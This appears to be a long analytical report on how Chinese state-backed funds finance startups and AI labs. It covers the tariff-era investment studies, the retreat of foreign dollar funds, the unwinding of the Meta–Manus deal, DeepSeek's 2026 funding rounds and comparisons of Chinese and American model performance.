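State funds may be most useful when private money disappears. Researchers could test this using the American tariffs of 2018 and 2019, which hit some Chinese industries much harder than others. Chen, Gong and Li (2022), in *Coming to the Rescue*, followed 5,518 venture funds that invested in manufacturing and compared the industries most exposed to tariffs with the rest. They counted a fund as state-backed if the government held at least 20 percent of it.

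In industries exposed to the tariffs, a private fund's chance of investing in a given quarter fell by just over 2 percentage points, compared with an average of 2.6 percent. For state-backed funds, the fall was less than 1 point, too little to distinguish from no change. The tariffs also cut the chance that a fund could sell its shares through a stock-market listing, but by about the same amount for both kinds of fund, so better exits do not explain why state funds kept investing. Chen and colleagues conclude that the state funds were following policy. Before the tariffs, one state fund for advanced manufacturing had put 80 percent of its manufacturing investments into chemicals and drugs. It then switched to electric motors and industrial machinery, which the tariffs covered.

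During the trade war, state funds concentrated on companies that already had investors, joining fewer first rounds in the exposed industries while continuing to fund later ones. According to the abstract in Renmin University of China's *RUC School of Economics lecturer publishes collaborative paper in JDE* (2025), startups with stronger innovation records were especially likely to get this later money. State funds therefore seem to have favoured proven companies, the opposite of the pattern for AI firms' first investments. Startups in the exposed industries also applied for more patents if state funds had been more active in their area, and most of the effect came from companies with private investors. Chen and colleagues think these companies were competing for state money.

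The study partly supports the case for patient capital. It shows that state funds kept financing companies when it became harder to list on the stock market, but it does not show that the investments paid off. The tariffs also targeted industries the Chinese government was already promoting, which might explain some of the state investment, although investment in targeted and other industries had moved together before the tariffs. The study covers manufacturing, which includes computers and electronics but few pure AI software firms.

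### Do joint investments do best?

Studies of other countries have mostly found that government venture money works better alongside private money. *The Effects of Government-Sponsored Venture Capital* (Brander, Du and Hellmann, 2010) covers 21,852 companies in 25 countries that first raised venture money between 2000 and 2008. Of those with some government-sponsored money, 18.9 percent had gone public or been acquired, compared with 15.3 percent of those with only private money. Companies that got less than half of their venture money from government-sponsored investors did better than those with only private money, but companies that got a large share from them did worse.

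In the version published in 2015, Brander and colleagues found that companies with both government and private venture investors raised more money than those with either kind alone, and that the extra money largely explained their better results. Countries with more government venture funding also had more venture funding per company and more funded companies, so public money mostly added to private money. In Canada, however, Brander, Egan and Hellmann (2008), in *Government Sponsored versus Private Venture Capital*, found signs that government funding crowded out private investment.

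More recent work is less favourable to government investors. Berger, Dechezleprêtre and Fadic (2024), in *What is the role of Government Venture Capital for innovation-driven entrepreneurship?*, studied OECD countries, which are mostly rich democracies. They found that companies with government venture money were riskier, raised less money later and produced less innovation. When private investors also invested, the companies matched those backed only by private investors in innovation and exits but did not beat them.

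By this standard, Chinese AI funding looks weak. About 57 percent of the state-backed AI firms had no private investor, and they received 48 percent of the government funds' AI money. In other countries, firms with no private investor tend to do worst. The comparison is imperfect because an intermediate fund counted as state-backed may have private investors and a private manager. Still, research on China supports the same conclusion. Suchard and Humphery-Jenner found in *Should governments run venture capital and private equity funds?* that private investors in China's government-owned venture firms had a positive effect.

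Results also depend on who picks the companies. *The performance of government-backed venture capital investments* (2025) covers more than 20,000 European deals from 2000 to 2018. Companies in which public investors invested directly did worse than those with private investors, while companies that received public money through other funds did better. The indirect public investors' advantage came entirely from choosing good fund managers. China's funds of funds could in principle gain in the same way, if officials choose managers for their skill rather than for the number of projects they bring to the city. Private investors in China follow the state's direct investments more readily than money that arrives through other funds, but the European result raises doubt about whether direct state investment is a good signal.

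Brander and colleagues' earlier version found that companies funded mostly by government did worst when they had raised the money in years when venture capital was plentiful. This suggests that officials add least when private investors are eager. In 2026 Chinese state funds are competing with private ones for popular AI companies, so they may be investing at the wrong moment. The earlier version also found that a small government share was an advantage only when the government supported privately owned venture firms rather than owning them. In China, however, state-backed managers run most of the capital.

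## Why have private and foreign investors pulled back in China?

State-linked investors now supply more than 90% of new commitments to Chinese private equity. Foreign and private investors had been the main source of capital since the 1990s, according to the Han Kun lawyers 李, 资 and 墙 in *再谈国资私募基金进行股权投资及退出的特殊要求*. Foreign money largely funded the growth of China's best-known internet companies. Much of it came through dollar funds, which were already pulling back when the United States restricted investment in Chinese AI in 2025.

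### How the dollar funds worked

A dollar fund raised its money abroad, often from American pension funds and university endowments. It bought shares in a holding company that the startup's founders had registered in a place such as the Cayman Islands. China limits foreign ownership of internet services, so the holding company usually controlled the Chinese business through contracts instead of shares. Once the business was large enough, the holding company listed in New York or Hong Kong, and the fund sold its shares for dollars. The arrangement didn't require a state investor, but it worked only as long as the Chinese and American governments both tolerated it.

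Funds that raised yuan inside China relied on the state much earlier. 李 and colleagues report that in 2019 the state's share among limited partners in yuan funds already exceeded 70 percent, and state-controlled managers ran about 31 percent of the capital. Yue puts the managers' share at 71 percent in mid-2026, but that figure appears to include managers in which the state holds only a minority stake. Colonnelli, Li and Liu (2023), in *Investing with the Government*, counted managers with any state ownership, and their averages for 2015 to 2019 imply that such managers ran a little under half of the capital. The increase in the managers' share is therefore probably closer to 25 points than to 40.

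Neither of the earlier figures includes foreign managers. When the dollar funds withdrew, founders had to turn to a yuan market where the state was already the biggest investor.

### The actions against internet companies

In November 2020 Chinese regulators stopped the listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's payments affiliate, two days before its shares were due to start trading. In April 2021 they fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan for abusing its market power. In July they opened a security review of the ride-hailing company Didi, days after it had listed in New York, and ordered app stores to remove its app. Later that month the government made companies that tutor children in school subjects become non-profits and barred them from raising money through listings.

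The actions weren't aimed at AI startups, but they hit companies that shared investors with them and had given venture funds their largest gains. Since February 2022, any internet platform with personal data on more than a million users has also had to pass a security review before it can list abroad, which made the usual exit for investors slower and less certain.

### A slower economy and fewer listings

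China's economy grew by only about 3 percent in 2022, as the housing market slumped and the government locked down Shanghai and other cities. *How State-Owned Equity Funds Respect Market Rules* (Yue, 2024) quotes an industry researcher who called 2023 probably the hardest year in the history of Chinese venture investing and expected 2024 to be similar.

Yuan funds depend on listings in mainland China to return cash to their investors. Private funds had backed 89 percent of the companies that joined Shanghai's STAR market for technology firms in 2022, according to a 2024 paper by the Bank of China's research institute. In August 2023 the securities regulator slowed new listings to support falling share prices. New listings on mainland exchanges fell from more than 400 in 2022 to about 100 in 2024. The drop left private limited partners short of cash for new funds, while city governments that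 want a chip factory can keep investing from their budgets.

The market has since recovered, but most private investors have not returned. Deals grew in 2025 for a second year while managers still struggled to raise money, according to a Bain report covered in Caixin's *China Private Equity Enters Consolidation Phase as Fundraising Crunch Persists* (2026). Fundraising then rose by almost 50% in the first half of 2026, to 1.05 trillion yuan, Yue reports. Because the state supplies most new commitments, that increase is a poor measure of private investors' confidence.

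### American limits on investment in Chinese AI

In August 2023, President Biden ordered limits on American investment in Chinese technology, and the Treasury Department's rule took effect on January 2, 2025. It bans Americans from investing in Chinese companies that develop AI for military, intelligence or mass-surveillance use, or that train a model using more than 10^25 computing operations, a scale that only the largest developers reach. Investors must report deals with companies that train a model using more than 10^23 operations or build AI to control robots. Congress wrote the limits into law in December 2025, added more technologies, and gave the Treasury 450 days to write new rules.

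An American fund can therefore still back a Chinese company that builds an app on somebody else's model. An American limited partner can also invest in a Chinese manager's fund if the manager agrees by contract to keep that money out of restricted deals. Some managers have built their funds around this exemption. According to Bloomberg's *China Venture Capital Boosting Parallel Funds for US Investors* (2026), at least two Chinese firms known for backing leading AI companies have used "parallel" funds. One of them, ZhenFund, set up one vehicle for American investors and another for everybody else. If ZhenFund backs a restricted AI company, it can invest through the second vehicle alone. American money still flows into other Chinese sectors, but AI developers get less of it.

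The rule came too late to have started the retreat. In June 2023, two months before Biden's order, Sequoia Capital, one of Silicon Valley's best-known venture firms, announced that it would split off its Chinese arm, now called HSG. But American politicians were already criticising such firms for funding Chinese technology, so the prospect of limits may have influenced investors before any limits were in place.

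### Manus and China's limits on leaving

Manus is an AI agent that carries out tasks such as browsing the web and writing reports. Its developer, Butterfly Effect, was founded in 2022 and had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. In May 2025, two months after Manus launched, the American venture firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment in Butterfly Effect. The company then closed its Chinese offices, laid off staff and moved to Singapore, which let it avoid the American limits on investing in Chinese AI firms, according to China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026). At the end of December, Meta bought the company for more than $2 billion.

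Meta's purchase of Manus was a very good exit for the startup's investors, but it didn't last. In spring 2026 China's National Development and Reform Commission ordered Meta to undo the purchase, on national security grounds according to ChinaTechNews' *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). Regulators objected that Manus had moved to Singapore without Chinese approval. Critics call such moves "Singapore-washing" when the company keeps its ties to China. Wendy Chang of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German research centre, sees the case as a signal that China will no longer tolerate attempts to get around its rules, according to China Money Network's *Tencent Enters Talks to Acquire Manus After Meta’s Deal Falls Through* (2026).

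By June, Meta had cut Manus off from its data systems and the founders were seeking $1 billion to buy the company back, according to Stan (2026) in *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*. A week later, The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026) described a $2 billion buyback plan by HSG, ZhenFund and Tencent. HSG and ZhenFund had backed Manus early and cashed out when Meta bought it. Manus was considering becoming a joint venture incorporated in China. In August, it announced that it would operate independently again and delete some users' data from the months under Meta. By October, it was competing in China's market for AI agents, after what Yu (2026) describes as a $500 million fresh start in *Manus returns to China's AI agent race with US$500 million reset*.

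A fund that backs a Chinese AI startup now has to allow for the chance that China will reverse a sale to an American company after the buyer has paid. Buyers will offer less because of this risk. New rules add to it. The State Council's first comprehensive regulation on investment abroad took effect on July 1, 2026, replacing separate ministry rules. It also covers individuals living in China, according to Han Kun's newsletter *汉坤专递* (2026), so it matters to founders who hold their shares through a foreign company.

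China's controls mainly target companies and technology leaving the country, since officials still want foreign money to come in. In March 2024, ten ministries promised foreign venture funds the same treatment as domestic ones and encouraged them to set up funds with government guidance funds, according to Han Kun's *私募基金 2024* (2025). But foreign investors care about getting their money out, and equal treatment when they invest doesn't help much with that.

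### How fund managers rate state investors

All these events could drive investors away even if nobody minded working with the state. Colonnelli and colleagues tested whether fund managers mind. This is hard to tell from actual deals, because state investors tend to be richer than private ones, and managers can accept only the money they are offered.

In an experiment run with Zero2IPO in late 2019, 688 fund managers each rated 20 invented investor profiles from 1 to 10 by how much they would like to work with that investor. Zero2IPO is a Chinese data company that also introduces fund managers to investors. A computer program randomly combined the features of each profile, including size, location, industry and any link to government. One profile described an investor in Guangdong that a state-owned company had set up with provincial money. The managers had a reason to answer honestly, because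 Zero2IPO promised to use their ratings to introduce them to real investors. They were also told to assume that each investor was already interested in them.

The average rating was about 6.4. The table shows how much each feature changed it.

| Feature of the investor | Change in rating |
|---|---|
| Any government tie | −0.11 |
| Tie to central government | −0.33 |
| Tie to provincial government | −0.11 |
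| Tie to local government | +0.11 (could be chance) |
| Any government tie, rated by private managers | −0.17 |
| Any government tie, rated by partly state-owned managers | +0.02 (could be chance) |
| At least 1 billion yuan already invested in funds | +0.15 |

On average, managers' dislike of state investors is small. It cancels about three quarters of the advantage of being a large investor, and Colonnelli and colleagues value it at nearly $70 million of investment, though they say their design can't measure the size precisely. The dislike also varies widely among managers. Private managers with above-average performance disliked state investors most, and partly state-owned managers didn't mind them. The gap between private and state-owned managers is less certain than it looks in the table, because it shrinks when the analysis allows for some managers giving higher ratings than others.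 Managers who invest in state-dominated industries such as construction and mining also seemed to mind less, but that comparison includes only 236 managers.

Interference in investment decisions seems to be the main reason. When Zero2IPO asked 361 of the same managers about state investors in late 2021, they most often named it as the main disadvantage and support from local government as the main advantage. This helps explain why the managers' dislike of state investors did not extend to local governments. A city can speed up a permit or find a factory site, whereas a central agency mostly imposes conditions.

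A companion survey of 312 investors gave a very different result. They most liked fund managers who already had government investors, which raised a manager's rating by 0.65 points. A record of high returns raised it by only 0.15. About 78 percent of these investors were partly state-owned, but the private ones had similar preferences. Colonnelli and colleagues suggest that state investors make a fund more valuable to its other investors while leaving less of that value to the manager.

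The experiment also suggests another reason why state-owned managers reported lower median returns than private ones, about 23 percent a year against 31 percent. If the best private managers avoid state money, officials will end up with weaker managers even without the favouritism or incompetence that critics blame.

The managers gave their ratings before the actions against internet companies, so their dislike of state investors can't explain why private money fell afterwards. Managers who preferred other investors in 2019 have since had far fewer to choose from, and many have probably accepted conditions they would once have refused. The sample also leans towards large and successful firms, which can be more selective about their investors. Smaller managers may always have been more willing to take state money.

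### Document 54 and the registration freeze

In June 2026 the Chinese government made it harder to become a fund manager. Private funds of all kinds manage 23 trillion yuan, and regulators penalised more than 1,700 entities from 2023 to 2025, according to Caixin's *China Tightens Oversight of $3.4 Trillion Private Fund Industry* (2026). Dagong lists corruption among the problems behind the new directive, Document 54.

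A would-be fund manager used to register a company and then apply to the Asset Management Association of China, the industry's self-regulatory body. Document 54 adds an earlier check nationwide, which some places, including Shenzhen and Zhejiang, already had. According to Conventus Law, local financial regulators and the securities regulator's local office now review the applicant together. The applicant can't register the company or use "private fund" in its name until it passes. Only provincial-level authorities and five large cities may carry out the review, so a district that wants more funds can't approve them itself.

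State-backed teams pass regulators' review more easily, partly because regulators ask what a fund plans to invest in as well as who its investors are. A team from a state-owned manufacturer can name suppliers it wants to invest in, while a team that has left a private venture firm has to line up startups before it knows whether it will have a fund.

No private equity or venture capital managers registered in June and only four did in July, most of them tied to state-backed logistics and manufacturing groups, according to Caixin's AI-written digest of Yue's article. The digest also reports that in the first half of 2026, one manager registered for every 18 that left the register.

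The government published Document 54 on June 5, so it can't explain most of that ratio. The number of managers was already shrinking. Chambers' *Investment Funds 2026* (2026) counts just 84 new private equity managers, apparently for all of 2025, and attributes the decline to stricter reviews, the removal of managers that broke the rules, and firms that chose to leave. The freeze could be temporary if provincial officials were still working out how to run the new review.

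Another proposal would directly reduce the supply of private money. In September 2026 the securities regulator proposed much higher wealth and experience requirements for people who invest in private funds, according to Caixin's *China Proposes Tougher Investor Rules for Private Funds* (2026). The aim is to protect people from losses they can't afford. State-owned companies and city funds could easily meet such requirements, so the state's share would probably rise further.

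### Can state money attract and displace private money at once?

Studies of AI firms and of cities found that private investment tends to follow state investment. This can be true even while private investors are leaving the market.

Suppose a country has 200 startups, 40 of them backed by the state. At first, private funds invest in half of each group, 20 state-backed startups and 80 others. Then private money becomes scarce, and the remaining funds prefer companies that officials have approved. They now invest in 28 of the 40 state-backed startups and 32 of the other 160. Private funds have cut their deals from 100 to 60, but researchers who compared the two groups would find that state backing raised a startup's chance of private money from 20 to 70 percent.

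Comparisons between cities have the same limitation. Cheng and colleagues found more private deals in cities where the state had increased its investing, relative to other cities. That comparison can't detect a fall that affects every city equally, and a deal that moves from one city to another looks like an increase. Their data also end in 2021, before most of the pullback.

The state's share of new commitments rose from 79 percent in 2021 to 90 percent in 2025, but this doesn't prove that the state displaced other investors. The share would have risen by the same amount if state commitments had stayed the same and private commitments had fallen by nearly 60 percent, or if private commitments had stayed the same and the state's had more than doubled.

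The timing suggests that state funds didn't cause most of the retreat. Dollar funds withdrew because of Chinese regulators, weak exits and American law, and state money filled part of the gap. The Chinese state displaced private investors mostly through regulation, by blocking listings and sales and making it harder to start a fund. Chinese officials do take seriously the risk that state funds will crowd out other investors, and the national working rules, *关于加强政府投资基金布局规划和投向指导的工作办法（试行）*, require the funds to avoid this.

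### Multinationals and Chinese technology companies

Some foreign money is returning through funds inside China. CM Venture Capital, the Shanghai firm that signed agreements with Hohhot and Liuyang in November 2026, invests for companies including GE, Henkel and the Japanese engineering firm Yokogawa. Yicai reports that the firm raised dollar funds abroad and paired them with funds inside China under a scheme that lets foreign investors bring money into onshore funds. Its founder, Zhou Min, says that partnerships with local governments give fund managers access to new capital and let the multinationals' venture arms take part.

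A multinational is less exposed than a venture fund to the problems that drove the dollar funds away. It may want a supplier or a new technology more than a quick exit, so a blocked listing hurts it less. A city official may find an industrial company easier to work with, because the company can bring customers and expertise as well as money. But these investors look for startups that fit their businesses, and American investors such as GE still have to follow the Treasury's rule. The agreements are only framework deals by one firm, which published no sums, so they are weak evidence that foreign investors are returning more widely.

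Chinese technology companies have taken over more of the venture funds' role in AI. Alibaba disclosed in 2024 that it had paid about $800 million for roughly 36 percent of the model developer Moonshot AI, far more than most venture funds could put into one company. In the Manus buyback, the early backers HSG and ZhenFund needed Tencent, which was in talks to become the largest shareholder. Tencent can hold its shares indefinitely and offer Manus to its own customers. It also develops AI products, so a startup that wants to compete with Tencent has good reason to look for money elsewhere, and a local government fund may be the easiest alternative.

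## How much of China's AI progress is owed to state capital?

DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax, Moonshot AI and 01.AI are among the best-known Chinese startups that have trained their own large language models. Technology companies, venture funds and, at DeepSeek, a hedge fund paid for most of their early work. State-linked investors have since bought shares in most of them, usually late. The credit state capital deserves therefore depends on when it was invested and on what the government supplied besides equity investment.

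### Five startups and their backers

Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, depended most on public institutions. Researchers from Tsinghua University, a state university in Beijing, founded it in 2019 to turn their work into products. Its 2023 investors included Alibaba, Tencent, several venture firms and a fund backed by China's national pension reserve. Between March and July 2025, state investors in four cities promised it another 2.8 billion yuan: 1 billion each from Hangzhou and Shanghai, 500 million from Zhuhai and 300 million from Chengdu. Zhipu raised just over 8.3 billion yuan before it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. If the cities paid in full, they supplied about a third of that.

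MiniMax, which listed a day after Zhipu, had taken less state money. Its founder, Yan Junjie, came from SenseTime, a member of the government's "national team". The game developer miHoYo, Alibaba, Tencent and venture funds supplied most of the roughly $1.5 billion that MiniMax raised before listing. A Shanghai state investor reportedly invested in 2025, when the company was already worth billions of dollars. Moonshot, which develops the Kimi models, started in 2023 with money from venture firms including HSG and ZhenFund. Alibaba then bought a 36 percent stake, and Tencent invested too.

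Alibaba has reportedly invested in three of the five labs, Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu, as Angela Zhang writes in The Wire China. Alibaba is a private company that also develops its own Qwen models. In February 2025 it announced that it would spend at least 380 billion yuan on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. At that rate, it would spend as much as the national AI fund's entire 60 billion yuan in less than six months.

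State money went to 01.AI after the company gave up training very large models in early 2025. Kai-Fu Lee, who once ran Google's business in China, founded 01.AI in 2023. It now adapts other Chinese developers' open-weight models, including DeepSeek's, for business customers, according to TechNode's *Kai-Fu Lee’s 01.AI secures Hangzhou state investment* (2026). In October 2026 state-backed investors in Hangzhou and the city's Linping district agreed to invest hundreds of millions of yuan, and 01.AI agreed to set up its headquarters in Linping. The deal looks like the kind of company recruitment that the State Council's 2025 guidelines were meant to discourage.

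### A hedge fund pays for DeepSeek

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund in Hangzhou that uses computer models to trade Chinese shares. In 2021 High-Flyer spent about 1 billion yuan on a cluster of some 10,000 Nvidia chips, a year before the United States stopped their export to China. High-Flyer's co-founder, Liang Wenfeng, set up DeepSeek in 2023. High-Flyer was DeepSeek's only funder until June 2026, according to the investment research site Sacra. DeepSeek released V3 and R1, the models that made it famous, and the first V4 models before it had any outside investors.

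Sacra attributes DeepSeek's decision to raise outside money to the growing amount of computing that AI development needs, especially for agents. DeepSeek spent about 11 billion yuan on AI infrastructure in the first seven months of 2026, on revenue of about 475 million yuan, according to 钛媒体's *DeepSeek千亿融资曝光*. DeepSeek had also become much more valuable, so Liang could raise a large sum while giving up little of the company.

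In June 2026 DeepSeek raised about 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion). TMTPost's *DeepSeek Completes Record $7.4 Billion First External Funding Round* (2026) reported that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, put in 20 billion yuan of that. Tencent invested 10 billion, the battery maker CATL 5 billion, and the e-commerce company JD.com, the game company NetEase and the venture firm IDG Capital 3 billion each. The national AI fund put in about 1 billion, or 2 percent of the round, which would cover 19 days of DeepSeek's infrastructure spending.

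DeepSeek's valuation became public because Anhui Korrun, a luggage maker, had to disclose to its shareholders that a subsidiary had invested in DeepSeek through a private equity fund. The filing put DeepSeek's valuation at more than 350 billion yuan after the round, according to Caixin's *DeepSeek Reaches $52 Billion Valuation in Round Backed by Tencent, CATL* (2026). At that valuation, 1 billion yuan buys a little under 0.3 percent of the company.

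The national AI fund got better terms than DeepSeek's other outside investors. Reuters' *China's AI startup DeepSeek closes over $7b funding with unusual deal structure* (2026), relaying a report by The Information, says the others had to invest through a partnership that Liang manages, with no votes and no right to sell for five years unless DeepSeek lists sooner. The state fund bought its shares directly in DeepSeek, with votes and no restriction on selling. It was therefore the only outside investor free to leave early, although officials promote state money as patient capital.

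The fund's votes give it little direct power. According to 钛媒体, Liang had raised his personal stake from 1 percent to 34 percent before the round and held all the voting rights. A holder of 0.3 percent can't outvote him. Small state stakes have carried influence elsewhere. In 2021 a state-backed investor bought 1 percent of the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and gained a board seat. The reports on DeepSeek mention votes but no board seat. The stake may still give officials better access to information, and it lets the government treat the company as partly its own.

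### The second round brings in state companies

DeepSeek began looking for more money within weeks. Fan and Li (2026) reported in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* that the company sought at least 10 billion yuan in July at a valuation of at least 480 billion, then told investors it was suspending the deal. Liang was frustrated by online posts about remarks he had supposedly made to first-round investors. Chinese media said the remarks concerned DeepSeek's reliance on Nvidia chips and China's persistent lag behind the United States, but Bloomberg had not verified the transcript.

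*China's AI leader DeepSeek raises $15B* (Gonzalez, 2026) reports that the talks resumed and DeepSeek raised its target twice. It secured 105.5 billion yuan ($15.8 billion), the largest venture financing ever for a Chinese AI company. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* gave the details, which the Chinese technology site 智东西 summarised. Company records published in November confirm many of the investors and the size of the stake they bought, but not the sum they paid.

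| Billion yuan | First round, June 2026 | Second round, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total raised | About 50 | 105.5 |
| Company's value afterwards | 351 | 615.5 |
| Liang Wenfeng | 20 | None reported |
| Tencent | 10 | 10 |
| CATL and related investors | 5 | 10 |
| Monolith, a venture firm | 3 | 7.5 |
| China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms company | None | About 8 |
| National AI fund | 1 | 1 |
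| Share from state-linked investors | 2% | 27% |

State-linked investors put about 28 billion yuan into DeepSeek's second round, and they have supplied 19 percent of the money the company raised in 2026. Most of the state-linked money came from state-owned companies and financial firms, including China Mobile, China Telecom, CITIC Securities and China Life. China Mobile alone invested about eight times as much as the fund the government created for AI.

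The state's share of DeepSeek's ownership is smaller. State-linked investors bought about 4.6 percent in the second round, and what remains of the national fund's first stake brings the state-linked total to nearly 5 percent. By the same calculation, Tencent holds about 4 percent. The state's real share may be higher, because some of the private funds that invested probably raised part of their money from state limited partners.

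The 31 partners who joined the second-round holding company have no votes either, according to 郑 (2026, *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？*). It is unclear whether the national fund's second billion came with votes. DeepSeek has hired CITIC Securities, one of its new investors, to prepare a listing on Shanghai's STAR market, so the investors may be able to sell long before five years are up.

### What became of the "national team"

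None of the five startups was on the national team of AI leaders, which the government had named years earlier. But the list is a poor test of whether officials can spot good startups. Four of the five did not exist when it reached 15 members in August 2019, and the other, Zhipu, was a few months old. The ministry also drew up the list before anyone had built a successful chatbot on a large language model.

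The first four members have had mixed results in developing AI models, the field that came to matter most. Stanford's AI Index counts "notable" models, which the research group Epoch AI selects by hand for technical advances, historical significance or heavy citation. It credits Alibaba with 11 in 2025, more than any other organisation except OpenAI and Google, and Baidu with one. Tencent and iFlytek are not among the 20 organisations listed, so neither had more than one.

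Alibaba and Tencent did more for the startups as investors, using profits from online shopping and games. DeepSeek's models made it what Reuters calls China's national AI champion. Reuters dates that status to early 2025, more than a year before the national AI fund bought any shares in the company.

### Did the state follow private success?

The order of events at DeepSeek supports this reading. The state first invested three years after the company started, and it put in most of its money at a share price about 45 percent above June's. Private investors also carried the early risk at MiniMax and Moonshot.

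Beraja and colleagues found that when a Chinese AI firm had both state and private investors, the state usually invested first, but most of the leading labs raised private money first, probably because private investors wanted to invest in them. State funds may matter more to the thousands of firms that no technology giant wants to own. State money can also help a company that already has private investors. DeepSeek raised about twice as much in its second round as in its first, and it might not have raised as much without state-owned companies.

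Zhipu is the strongest example of state capital making a difference. Chinese cities invested in the company when it was losing far more money than it earned, soon after the United States had restricted its access to American technology. Their investment may have kept it competitive. But Zhipu also had wealthy private shareholders, and there is no way to know whether they would have provided the money if the cities had not.

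Public spending on electricity and universities may have helped all the labs, including those that took no state investment. Electricity is the clearest example. China's power system has never had a reserve margin below 80 percent, twice what it needs, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). State-owned companies run the grid and much of the generation. DeepSeek is reportedly building a large data centre in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia, a region with abundant coal and wind power, and will use its new funding mainly for computing, according to Global Times' *DeepSeek plans to raise $15b in new funding round* (2026). Public universities train most of the labs' engineers.

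The state has been least able to help with chips. It has put huge sums into domestic chip makers, but the labs still want Nvidia's chips. The Information reported that the Chinese price of a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips rose from about 15 million yuan to 19 million during the four months of DeepSeek's second round. That is more than five times the price in most countries, and one reason DeepSeek doubled the size of the round. At 19 million yuan each, DeepSeek's 105.5 billion yuan would buy about 5,500 servers. The same servers would cost less than $3.2 billion elsewhere.

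The price difference matters when comparing funding with results, because some of the money invested in Chinese labs covers costs caused by American export controls.

### Zhang's platform argument

Angela Zhang and London Business School's S. Alex Yang argue that China's government runs its technology industry much as a company like Apple runs an app store, an arrangement they call "platform state capitalism". The government first attracts companies with subsidies and other benefits. It then sets rules for how they deal with one another, and finally restricts their exit so that what they have built stays in the system. Zhang rejects the idea that Beijing is simply backing a national champion.

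On this view, DeepSeek is what business scholars call a complementor, a company whose products make a platform more valuable to its other users. DeepSeek gives its models away, and developers around the world use them. If those models run well on Chinese chips, more developers will buy the chips and write software for them. Zhang argues that the national AI fund bought a stake to keep DeepSeek's products in line with the aim of spreading Chinese chips.

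The Manus case showed how seriously Beijing takes companies' exits. The national fund got terms that no private investor got, whether it insisted on them or was offered them. DeepSeek's second-round investors cover much of the supply chain. They include the memory-chip makers CXMT and GigaDevice, the state-owned chip manufacturer SMIC, CATL for power equipment, and Geely and Midea, which could put AI models into cars and appliances.

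The supply-chain companies that invested in DeepSeek could have come together without direction from Beijing. CATL was trying hard to sell power equipment to AI data centres when it decided to invest, according to The Information. A chip maker wants DeepSeek as a customer for the same reason that Nvidia wants OpenAI. Zhang accepts that Google, Microsoft and Nvidia invest in labs to strengthen their own businesses, and nobody in Washington had to organise them. Showing that Beijing organised DeepSeek's investors would require evidence that officials invited them or set conditions, and none has been published so far. Liang also had enough control over the round to halt it because he was annoyed.

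DeepSeek's spending also fits poorly with Zhang's argument. Its models run on Huawei's chips, but the company doubled a funding round partly because Nvidia's chips had become more expensive. If the fund's stake was meant to steer DeepSeek towards domestic hardware, it has only partly worked.

The app-store comparison is flawed because an app store has one operator, while Chinese cities each pursue their own jobs and tax revenue. Four cities bought into Zhipu, and Hangzhou won 01.AI's headquarters. Zhang's model fits the central government's rules on foreign listings, sales and technology transfer better than it fits state shareholdings. It is still a useful corrective, because a government that controls investors' exits has influence over a lab whether or not it owns a stake.

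### How close are Chinese models?

The AI Index put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 percent in March 2026. The Next Web compared that gap with the 23-fold American lead in private investment and asked whether China had found a way to compete without the money, but both figures are easy to misread.

The 2.7 percent gap comes from Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and choose the better one. Arena turns these choices into ratings like those of chess players. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 led with 1,503, and ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0-Preview was the best Chinese model with 1,464. Only the 39-point difference is meaningful, because the scale's starting point is arbitrary. Under the usual formula, the chance that people prefer the leader is 1 / (1 + 10^(−39/400)), or about 56 percent. If Arena subtracted 1,000 points from every model,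 that chance would not change, but the gap would become 8 percent.

A 56 percent preference means the two models were close in ordinary conversation, where many questions are too easy to separate good models. Tests of harder work show a clearer gap. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, every leading model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, ranging from four to 14. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind in April 2026.

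In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 points out that the gap in months between Chinese and American models depends on how one counts, because developers release models at intervals. Suppose the best American model scores 100 in January and its successor scores 110 in July, and a Chinese model scores 105 in September. The Chinese model is eight months behind if measured from the January model, which it beat, and two months behind if measured from the July model, which it did not. A straight line between the two American scores reaches 105 in April, which puts the Chinese model five months behind. An estimate of eight months can therefore be compatible with one of four or five.

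The lag may have shortened in early 2026. Epoch AI found that since January the best open-weight models, most of which are Chinese, had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. At the end of 2026 the strongest public models still come from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

### Which money produced the Chinese models?

American organisations produced 59 notable models in 2025, and Chinese organisations produced 35. China produced about 14 times as many models per dollar of private investment as the United States. But most of the Chinese models came from organisations whose funding the investment figures leave out.

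| Developers | Notable models in 2025 | Main source of money |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, ByteDance, Ant Group, Baidu | 16 | The companies' own revenue |
| Tsinghua University, Shanghai AI Lab, a Shenzhen institute of the Chinese University of Hong Kong | 7 | Mostly government |
| DeepSeek | 4 | High-Flyer |
| Moonshot, Zhipu, MiniMax | 8 | Outside investors, including cities at Zhipu |

The split is approximate, because a model with authors at two organisations can count for both, and Tsinghua and Zhipu often work together. Still, only about eight of the 35 came from startups that had raised money from outside investors, which is what the investment figures count. Adding an estimate of state venture investment would still leave out what Alibaba, ByteDance and High-Flyer spend on their own research. The American total likewise leaves out research that Google, which produced 14 notable models,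 pays for itself.

Judging roughly from the table, public money had a large part in ten of the 35 models, or 29 percent, if one credits it with every model from the universities and the Shanghai lab and with Zhipu's three. Most of that support was research funding. Startup investment by state funds helped finance Zhipu's three models and perhaps MiniMax's two.

Until the spring of 2026, China's strongest models also owed little to state shareholdings. A hedge fund paid for DeepSeek's R1, which briefly matched the top American model in February 2025. CAISI judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model when it came out in November 2025, and Moonshot's main backers were Alibaba, Tencent and venture funds. ByteDance, which led in March 2026, is a private company with large profits. DeepSeek's second funding round makes it less likely that state shareholdings will continue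 to matter so little.

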